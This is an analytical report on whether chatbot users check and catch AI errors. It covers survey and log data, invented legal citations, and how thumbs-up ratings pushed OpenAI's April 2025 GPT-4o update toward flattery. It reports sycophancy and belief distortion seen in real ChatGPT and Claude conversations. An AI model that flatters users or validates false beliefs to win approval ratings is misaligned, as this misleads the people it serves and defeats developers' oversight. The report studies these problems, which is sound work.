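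Part of the reason is that Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which the web is confusing, and made the chatbot's wrong answer the most common misleading one in the search results. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants is more famous and many websites call it the first. Someone who checked could easily find the chatbot's mistake repeated. Most everyday questions are easier to check. But real chatbots are trained on the web and search it, so their mistakes will often come from the same sources as the pages a user finds when checking them.

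Checking can even make people more likely to believe an error. Yazan and colleagues cite five earlier experiments in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading news article as true. In their own study, participants said they looked mainly for agreement between sources. Because they had seen the chatbot's answer first, they could stop at the first page that matched it.

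Half the participants got a warmer chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The warm style didn't change how often people checked, but it made them more likely to side with the chatbot when it was wrong. The reported coefficients imply that a typical participant chose the chatbot's wrong answer about 35% of the time with the neutral version and 53% with the warm one. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when Yazan and colleagues asked how they had decided whom to trust. So a style that users tend to like can lower $d$, the chance that a check exposes an error, without changing $v$. The statistical evidence that warmth made people side with the wrong chatbot is only moderately strong ($p = 0.03$), and warmth had no significant effect on accuracy.

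This study included only people who agreed to install tracking software, and many others dropped out rather than do so. Those who stayed answered trivia questions for very small payments. A patient reading about her own diagnosis would probably search harder and judge the results more carefully.

### What users say they do

Surveys are more encouraging. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said never, and 1.4% said always. The most common method was looking for more information online, and reading the sources the AI provided was also popular. Four in five had noticed at least one inaccurate answer in the past 30 days.

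*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users. Most were students, and three quarters worked or studied in computing or engineering. When asked what kinds of output they always verified, 68.0% ticked factual content, and 67.3% agreed that they double-checked a chatbot's information before acting on it.

Other surveys found lower rates of checking. The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis use AI for everything from medicine to news, but rarely fact-check* (November 2026) reports that 38% of Israelis surveyed said they verified AI answers against other sources. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) reports that 35% of more than 1,000 American workers told Resume Now, which sells résumé software, that they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it.

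| Source | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking on a source in Google's AI summary | 1% of visits |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking on a source | At most about 12% |
| Anthropic | Checking a fact within the chat | 8.7% of conversations |
| Biswas and Lin | Asking for support or disputing the answer | 28.7% of replies to checkable answers |
| Yazan and colleagues | Opening any other page in a paid quiz | 62% to 64% of participants per question |
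| The Jerusalem Post | Saying that one verifies against other sources | 38% of respondents |
| Pyae | Saying that one always verifies factual content | 68% of respondents |
| Warren and colleagues | Saying that one verifies some of the time | 94.7% of respondents |

Much of the gap between the surveys and the logs comes from their different denominators. The surveys count people, while the logs count visits, conversations or replies. If every user checked one answer in fifty, an accurate survey would find that 100% of users sometimes verify answers, and an accurate log would show checks on 2% of answers. For discovering errors, the share of wrong answers that users check matters far more than the share of users who ever check one.

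The wording of a survey question also affects how much checking people report. Pyae asked what people "always verify", which presupposes that they verify something, and ticking a box is easier than recalling what one did with the last ten factual answers. When Warren and colleagues offered "always" as a frequency for verifying in general, only 1.4% of people chose it. In the Israeli survey, 38% of respondents said that they verified AI answers, but 55% said that they regularly read AI summaries and then consulted other sources. Some of that reading was probably done out of curiosity and not to test the summary.

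People may also report the habits they would like to have. After Yazan and colleagues' quiz, 115 of the 199 participants said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. In the browser records, far fewer people varied their behaviour this way, at least with ordinary websites. The comparison is rough, because someone can be selective in daily life and still check all six questions in a paid quiz.

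Logs, by contrast, underestimate checking because they miss users who compare an answer with what they already know, ask a colleague, or switch to another device. In interviews for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), regular users described verifying answers elsewhere as a routine part of their work, and one opened several chatbots side by side to compare them. A log from any one chatbot would record very little of this. Based on both kinds of evidence, most people check sometimes, but most answers probably go unchecked.

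### When it makes sense not to check

Defenders of the reply needn't be troubled by a low average. Nobody should spend ten minutes verifying a film recommendation. A sensible person checks when the expected benefit is greater than the effort, which one can write as

$$p \times d \times H > c$$

where $p$ is how likely the user thinks it is that the answer is wrong, $d$ is again the chance that a check exposes an error, $H$ is the harm that she would avoid, and $c$ is the cost of checking. If people follow this rule, the unchecked answers are mostly the ones where mistakes are rare or cheap.

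In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, participants said they were more likely to verify an AI answer when a mistake would matter, when they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when it seemed illogical. About 11% said they didn't verify at all. Among Warren and colleagues' respondents, 39% gave high stakes as a reason for checking, and 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-play and games. Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, so it doesn't show that users actually catch the serious errors.

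The effort of checking, $c$, can be larger than it looks. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, argues that checking is a different kind of work from writing. A writer usually knows when she is done, but a checker has no obvious place to stop because she doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Some people respond by no longer using AI for a task rather than by skipping the check. Twenty-two participants in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* had stopped using AI for particular tasks while still using it for others.

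But a policy that is sensible for each user can still leave an expensive error in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taxpayer thinks there is a 5% chance that the chatbot is wrong about her home office. A mistake would cost her $500, and half an hour reading the official guidance would give her an 80% chance of finding it. The check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20 to her, so if she values the half hour at $25, she is right to skip it. But if the chatbot is wrong and 1,000 people a day ask the same question and also skip the check, together they lose $500,000 a day. Her calculation leaves out the value of her discovery to the other 999, a benefit economists call a positive externality.

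As chatbots improve, users have less reason to check their answers. Suppose a check would save a user $400 if the answer is wrong. If she thinks the chance of a mistake is 1%, the check is worth only $4 to her. Better models therefore make fewer errors, but fewer people look for each one that remains.

The rule also depends on a good estimate of $p$. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". That works well for clumsy errors but badly for a clear, friendly answer that tells the taxpayer what she hoped to hear, because the qualities that make the answer pleasing also lower her estimate of $p$. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, participants who said they were familiar with a topic did worse than others when the chatbot was wrong about it. Participants who knew more AI vocabulary, such as "hallucination"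 and "prompt", did better on the wrong answers, although they didn't check more often.

Checking a random sample of answers would find hidden errors more reliably than checking the ones that look suspicious. An individual user has no reason to check at random, but an auditor or the developer might.

### When one person's discovery serves everyone

It may be enough for a few users to check answers if one report leads to a fix for everyone, as in the earlier example of 1,000 taxpayers. Professionals know enough to check answers quickly, and they often have a duty to do so, so their discoveries could protect people who never check.

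The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in which lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the judge fined the lawyers who had cited them. The error could come out even if the lawyers who used ChatGPT were careless, because the other side had every reason to check. Other lawyers then learned of the risk from the case.

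Most chatbot answers have no opposing party looking for mistakes, and many apply to fewer people than a tax rule does. A mistake about one tenant's lease or one couple's quarrel may never recur in a recognisable form, so the user is often the only person who could find it.

Developers also tend not to learn about errors that users discover outside the chat. If the taxpayer finds the right rule on a government website and closes both windows, the chatbot's log looks the same as it would if she had been satisfied. Her check has raised $q$ without raising $r$, the chance that the error reaches the signal. The in-chat challenges that Biswas and Lin counted are more useful because the developer at least has a record of them.

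### Errors that surface without anyone checking

Users discover many errors just by using an AI's answer. A script crashes, a spreadsheet formula returns an error message, or a recommended restaurant turns out to have closed last year. Other errors contradict something the user already knows, as when a meeting summary gets her job title wrong. In Warren and colleagues' survey, four in five respondents had noticed inaccurate answers in a month, and mistakes like these probably made up a good part of them. That figure is good evidence that users often discover errors, but it doesn't measure how many they missed, because people can't report errors they didn't notice.

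A made-up source is easy to detect if the user clicks on its link and finds that the website doesn't exist. This happened to one of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed. But Pew's figures suggest that almost nobody may click on the links.

Even code has errors that running it won't reveal. A crash is easy to notice, but a script that skips every customer with an accent in their name, without an error message, produces a total that looks fine. Running the script would reveal the mistake only to someone who knows roughly what the total should be.

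Omissions are even harder to notice. If a chatbot lists four of a medicine's five side effects, a reader who checks each one will find that all four are correct. To find the missing one, she would have to compare the list with a complete one, which means already suspecting that something was left out.

Much personal and business advice is a credence good, like the cold remedy. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that her plan for a café is excellent, and the café fails after eighteen months. She can blame the rent, the weather or a new competitor, and she may be partly right. She could not have looked up whether her plan was good, so even if she had tried to check the chatbot's answer, she would have been unlikely to find the mistake.

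## Do people use an AI less once they have caught it being wrong?

Suppose the auditor's letter arrives and the taxpayer realises that the chatbot misled her. If she is annoyed but keeps her subscription, the developer loses nothing. The market channel works only if people who find an error change what they do as well as what they think of the AI.

### Reliance after a visible error

Research on this question usually starts from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model forecast and make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. The paper named this *algorithm aversion*. If people treated chatbots this way, developers would face harsh discipline, losing customers over mistakes that the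 same customers would forgive in a human adviser.

A recent experiment with generative AI found a milder reaction. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing a correct diagram would earn them $0.50. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

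People pay less for a tool they have seen fail more often. But bids fell by only 22% between the first group and the last, while the success rate participants saw fell by 44%, from 90% to 50%. Someone who took those rates at face value and didn't mind risk would have bid $0.45 in the first group and $0.25 in the last. Ten attempts are a small sample, and participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may also have been doubting their own skill.

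*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to a longer run of errors in conversation. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. Depending on the condition, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it persuaded them.

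In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation with an AI. On the fifth question, which they were unsure about, an AI that had been right four times persuaded 95% of them to change their answer, and one that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61%. People this unsure would change their answer about 40% of the time by chance, so some of the 61% would have switched anyway, but the AI still persuaded others after four exposed errors in a row.

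Participants resisted wrong advice better when they knew something about the subject. In a later experiment, the fifth question was one they had answered correctly and with great confidence. The adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67% of them to abandon the right answer, compared with 21% for the adviser that had always been wrong. This weakens the discipline that discovered errors impose in practice, because people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't know.

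When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, the adviser's record made no detectable difference to how much students relied on it. When students were unsure of an answer, the always-right adviser persuaded 90% of them and the always-wrong one 89%. These students did rate the always-wrong adviser as incorrect somewhat more often than the always-right one, so they had apparently noticed some signs of its errors, but they relied on it just as much.

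Jones and colleagues also compared the AI with human advisers, this time always giving feedback. On the last question, an AI that had been right four times persuaded 90% of participants, while one that had been right only twice persuaded 55%. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. A mediocre record therefore reduced the AI's persuasiveness much more than it reduced people's, which resembles algorithm aversion. But participants trusted the AI so much at first that, after being wrong half the time, it was still about as persuasive as a human who had been right every time.

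These experiments measured whether an AI persuaded people, not whether they kept using it. Participants couldn't stop using the AI, look anything up or switch to a rival, as real customers can. But they learned of each error immediately and with certainty, which real customers seldom do. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with persuading people. Participants who had the always-wrong adviser thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. Customers who can't tell which happened may forgive a developer whose training caused the problem.

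### How trust recovers, and for which topics

Outside the laboratory, many people say that catching an error did not change their trust in the AI. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of participants reported that their trust was the same after they had experienced false output, 20% that it had fallen slightly and 31% that it had fallen a lot. Some of the 31% seem to have first learned of the problem from an example in the survey itself, so they answered within minutes of learning about it, and their loss of trust may not have lasted.

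Two experiments with robots suggest how quickly trust can recover. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot that gathered information on a building site fell from 74.2 to 54.1 when it failed. After the robot showed a sad face and apologised, trust rose to 61.0, about a third of the way back. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust began to recover within the session even without an explanation, and with one it recovered almost fully. However, a physical failure such as dropping something is different from a chatbot giving bad tax advice, and neither study followed people for long.

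If chatbots work similarly, recovery weakens discipline, because an apology takes the developer no effort and doesn't correct the error. Users also tend to like a gracious apology, so approval training would probably make a model better at apologising whether or not it made the model more accurate. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites research in which clumsy handling of errors led users to abandon the conversation, which gives developers a reason to improve how a chatbot responds to its errors before they reduce the errors themselves.

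Ideally, a user who caught an error would lose trust only where the AI is weak. The taxpayer would stop asking about deductions but still ask for recipes. People do sometimes limit their distrust to certain kinds of questions. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions outside their own knowledge. But a surprising failure doesn't always reduce trust more than a less surprising one. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, and found no significant difference in the bids ($0.23 against $0.25).

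Selective distrust protects the user but does not penalize the developer. A subscription covers tax questions, recipes and everything else at one price, so if the taxpayer stops asking about tax but keeps paying for the rest, the developer's revenue doesn't change.

### Why use can rise while trust falls

Surveys of the public show a similar gap between what people notice and what they do. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Among those who ever got news this way, 57% said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. New users could account for the whole rise, and the 57% leaves out people who stopped because of errors. But more than half of the people still using chatbots for news had noticed errors and kept using them. Few of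 them preferred chatbots to other sources, since only 1% of adults named chatbots as their preferred source of news.

Programmers are a better test because they find many errors quickly. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of them each year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, however, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reports that active distrust rose from 31% to 46% over the same period.

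The trust figures in Stack Overflow's latest survey, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), can't be compared directly with the previous year's because the new question offered different answers. More than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, which the company calls a huge increase from 31% in 2025. But the most popular answer, chosen by 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", and someone who had reported distrust in 2025 could choose that without having changed their mind. Only 7% trusted AI with important work decisions, and 12% didn't trust it for most tasks.

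The share with a favourable view of AI tools is easier to compare, and it barely changed, from 60% in 2025 to 62% in 2026. Use remained heavy, with 73% of coding assistant users using them every day, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). The respondents are volunteers, so none of these figures describes all programmers.

A person can sensibly keep using a tool that she trusts less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good answer saves a programmer 20 minutes and a bad one costs her 60. If $p$ is the share of bad answers, the average saving per answer in minutes is

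$$20(1 - p) - 60p = 20 - 80p$$

If 10% of the answers are bad, she saves 12 minutes each time, on average. If she then discovers that the true figure is 20%, she has good reason to be disappointed, but she should keep using the AI because it still saves her 4 minutes. She should stop only if more than a quarter of the answers are bad and she knows of a better option, which would not include a rival chatbot with the same faults.

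Someone who has caught an AI being wrong may judge each new model afresh. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) compares AI tools to a kitchen knife that keeps changing its shape, weight and edge. Other users protect themselves by not depending on AI alone. In a March 2026 Stack Overflow survey on how programmers learn, lack of trust was the main barrier for both daily and weekly users. Only 1% of respondents used AI with no other resource, and 58% combined it with technical documentation.

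Defenders of the reply can fairly object that total use is the wrong measure. If most people are taking up AI for the first time, the market can grow while its least accurate developer goes out of business. Use might also have grown faster if the tools had made fewer mistakes. Discipline depends on whether a developer that errs more loses customers to one that errs less, and surveys of AI in general can't show that.

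### Invented citations in court

Court filings, like the one in *Mata v. Avianca*, offer nearly ideal conditions for discovering an AI's errors. After that case in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the story would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, he called this assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, most often citations to cases that don't exist. The database held 129 decisions in May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*), 712 by that December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

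Charlotin's count of cases rose eighteenfold in a year and a half, but that doesn't mean AI became less accurate. Lawyers and people representing themselves were using AI more, judges were more alert to it, and more people were sending Charlotin cases. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the count, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without any trouble or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

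The count has also begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November, though the last figure will grow as the quarter ends and late reports come in. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The trend may not hold everywhere. In Britain, Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) lists 76 suspected or confirmed cases as of 3 September, and Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached its hundredth case eight weeks later.

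If Charlotin is right about the cause, the fall is good evidence that developers have reduced a kind of error that people catch. It is weaker evidence that court cases made them do it, because invented sources annoy every customer and developers had many other reasons to remove them. Lawyers who had read about the fines may also have started checking for invented sources.

The lawyers pay the fines. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reviewed the US entries in October 2026 and found 587 that involved a lawyer. Of these, courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 and ordered payment in 158, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. In one June 2026 case, a federal appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

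This affects a developer only if lawyers then choose a different product, but the database lists the AI tool as implied or unidentified in 466 of the 587 entries. A lawyer who reads about one of these cases learns that AI invents citations but not which developer's AI did. Developers therefore share the blame, as Klein and Leffler warned.

Lawyers do not always become careful after their errors are caught. Masnick describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, who cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who attributed fake quotations to real decisions. The lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI committee, responded by removing the quotation marks but left the inaccurate description of the cases in place. The court ordered him, not his firm, to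 pay $2,500.

Fake references also appear in scientific papers, where no opponent is looking for them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that AI had invented at least 146,932 of those that appeared in 2025. Preprint moderators and journal editors caught only a fraction of them. A fake reference is as easy to look up in a paper as in a legal brief, but a peer reviewer gains very little by checking.

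### Competition on accuracy

AI companies compete on accuracy, which suggests that they expect customers to care about it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it advertised that, by its own measurements, the model's answers with web search turned on were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-4o. Programmers also seem to distinguish between AI companies. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, about equal numbers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but slightly more wanted to keep using Anthropic's. The survey doesn't show whether accuracy was the reason.

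An AI product can also have a better reputation for accuracy than it deserves. Companies sell specialised research tools to lawyers as safer than general chatbots, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which such tools gave false answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Perplexity, an AI search engine, is marketed on its citations. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) reports that a firm called Haus Research checked 1,826 of these citations, all for facts about technology companies, and found that 34.7% led to pages that wouldn't open or contained none of the relevant figures. The AI Downside exists to document AI's failures, so it is unlikely to publicise a favourable audit, but the result would not be surprising given how rarely people click on an AI's sources.

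The market can reward the more accurate developer only if customers can tell which one that is. Suppose chatbot A is wrong 5% of the time and chatbot B 10%, and a user asks each of them 100 questions. If she notices every error, there is a nearly 90% chance that she will see fewer from A. If she notices only one error in five, she will see an average of one from A and two from B. The chance that A looks better then drops to about 61%, with a 21% chance of a tie and an 18% chance that B looks better.

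She could use both systems for longer, but the developers may replace the models before she learns much. Large customers can compare them faster. An accounting firm can put 5,000 old tax questions with known answers to both systems in an afternoon and buy the better one. If it publishes the results, the taxpayer benefits too. Independent tests could give everyone this kind of information, but tests like these work only for questions that already have agreed answers, which excludes most advice about cafés and quarrels.

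More experience doesn't help if one system's errors are harder to notice. Suppose that A gets 5 answers in 100 wrong and B gets 10 wrong, but users notice half of A's errors, which tend to be clumsy, and only a tenth of B's. In 100 answers from each, a user will notice an average of 2.5 errors from A and one from B. The longer she compares them, the more certain she becomes that B is more trustworthy.

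## What do approval ratings record before the consequences are known?

The training channel depends on what people know when they rate an answer, and developers usually collect ratings early. A rating is *foresight feedback* if the rater gives it before learning the consequences, so it rests on her forecast of them. The result comes seconds after the forecast for the crashing script and two years after it for the home-office deduction. The man with a cold never learns the result.

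### How soon people rate an answer

Paid raters have only minutes for each task. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes the newspaper's interview with a woman who rates answers for Google's Gemini chatbot. Google's contractor cut her time per task from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, and sometimes more. Reading two such responses takes about four minutes, so she might have time to look up one tax rule, but not to check every claim. Workers who rated Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*.

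Ordinary users rate answers by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in the chat. They have no deadline, so the taxpayer could reopen a two-year-old conversation and click thumbs-down, but she has little reason to.

Developers also run *A/B tests*, in which some users get a new version of the model and the rest keep the old one, typically for days or weeks. OpenAI uses these tests to compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Patterns of use can show things that no single rating does, such as whether people come back the next day.

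| Signal | Timing | Crashing script | Home-office deduction | Cold remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison | Minutes | Caught if the rater runs it | Caught if the rater looks up the rule | Caught if the rater looks it up |
| Thumbs rating | During the chat | Usually caught | Missed | Missed |
| A/B test | Days or weeks | Caught | Missed | Missed, and the user may seem more satisfied |

For the two slow errors, the paid rater is the most likely to catch the mistake, because checking is her job. The other two would have to find out from later events. A longer test wouldn't help with the cold, and for the tax answer it would have to run for two years, which is longer than the 15 months or so that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model before OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.

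### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a well-documented case of short-term ratings misleading a developer. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and that were meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training score.

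OpenAI reasonably added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

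Giving more weight to thumbs ratings can lead training to reward flattery, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 2 points higher on thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings make up a tenth of the total score, flattery loses 0.7 points overall (−0.9 + 0.2), so training discourages it. If they make up four tenths, flattery gains 0.2 points (−0.6 + 0.8). Flattery gains whenever thumbs ratings make up more than a third of the total. This can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery, and each signal may still look reasonable when a developer examines it alone.

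OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks. The automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its guidelines for the model discouraged it and some of its researchers were working on related problems.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose among several candidate versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then ran A/B tests of those with some of its users. The clear winner was a version that staff called HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers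 and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The only warning came from people whose job was to talk to the model and judge its manner. OpenAI says some of these expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but none explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. In either case, managers had to weigh a few people's unease against favourable numbers from real users, and they launched the update.

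OpenAI began releasing the new version of the model on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was giving them lavish, unearned praise. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

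Defenders of the reply can fairly count this as a success. The public found in two days what OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company reversed a decision its own metrics supported. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let some users try updates before launch, and to block a launch over problems such as deception even when A/B tests looked good. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the human testers, and the last promise addresses that directly.

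But users could see the fault in an ordinary chat, without waiting for any consequences. When one of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential", which was clearly bad advice. The same flattery about a more plausible café would have looked like an ordinary opinion. The episode therefore shows that users can discover obvious errors very quickly, but it provides little evidence about the tax answer.

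The A/B tests probably missed a fault that the public found so quickly partly because they average over users, while a public complaint needs only one person to make it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 users in 100 slightly prefer the new version, 30 don't care and 10 strongly dislike it. The new version wins the test easily. People in the test see only their own conversations, where a compliment might seem sincere. After launch, the 10 post screenshots, and some of the 60 see them and realise that ChatGPT has been calling everyone a genius.

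The correction was also incomplete. OpenAI withdrew the conspicuous flattery in days, but the version it restored, a late-March update called GG, was among "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. A milder form of the flattery therefore stayed in use for more than three months, until a less validating default model, GPT-5, arrived in August.

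Some of the early evidence about that milder form looked like praise. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but OpenAI's investigators were then searching for fraud and foreign influence operations, not signs of psychological distress. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The count can't show how many of these crises the chatbot caused, but it suggests that some of the most seriously affected users would have given ChatGPT a thumbs-up for weeks.

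Market pressure pushed both towards and away from honesty. Some customers found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### How users rated potentially harmful conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how people rate everyday conversations with Claude, and whether the ratings fall when a conversation might harm the user. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders can't get.

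Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of risk. A conversation might distort a user's beliefs, for instance if Claude confirms that her neighbours are spying on her. It might replace her moral judgment with Claude's, if she asks whether her boyfriend is a bad person and accepts the verdict. Or it might lead her to act against her own values, if she sends him a break-up message that Claude wrote. The researchers call these outcomes *disempowerment*. They could rarely see what happened to users afterwards, so they mainly measured the potential for it.

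The first part of the study covers 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with no relevant risk, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

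These rates are low but vary greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. When the AI distorted users' beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with what they already thought and rarely by making up facts, so a check for made-up facts would miss most of these cases.

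Most of the December conversations had no ratings, so for the second part Sharma and colleagues turned to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up in 79.8% of them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than that, for all three kinds of harm. The pattern held across topics, so it doesn't arise just because people who ask about their relationships rate more generously than programmers.

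They then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Here the ratings split:

- When users had apparently acted against their own values, or adopted a moral judgment that wasn't theirs, thumbs-up ratings were well below average. Many of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then said that they regretted it.
- When users had apparently adopted false beliefs, thumbs-up ratings were still above average. Some of them thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

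Part of this difference comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They used expressions of regret as one of the main signs of a harmful action, and people who express regret unsurprisingly give low ratings. The result for moral judgments may also rest on few conversations, since the December sample contained no detected cases. The finding about false beliefs is more informative because the researchers didn't use regret to identify those cases.

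Timing explains much of the regret that shows up in ratings. Someone who sends an ill-judged message to an ex-boyfriend may get an angry reply within the hour, while the chat is still open, and can then tell Claude what happened and click thumbs-down. An audit letter would arrive too late to be reported in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues also point out that people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so, leaving the developer with only their earlier rating, or none.

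But timing can't be the whole explanation, because some users with false beliefs had already suffered the consequences. In about 50 such cases from the December sample, users had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements, and some had lost money or faced legal trouble. Most still expressed belief rather than regret. They would probably have given an equally favourable rating after the event, because they had noticed the loss but didn't connect it with anything Claude had got wrong.

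These cases may also be more common than the ones users regret. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and 0.018% showed signs of harmful actions. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers could count only what users mentioned in the chat.

### What the high ratings do and don't prove

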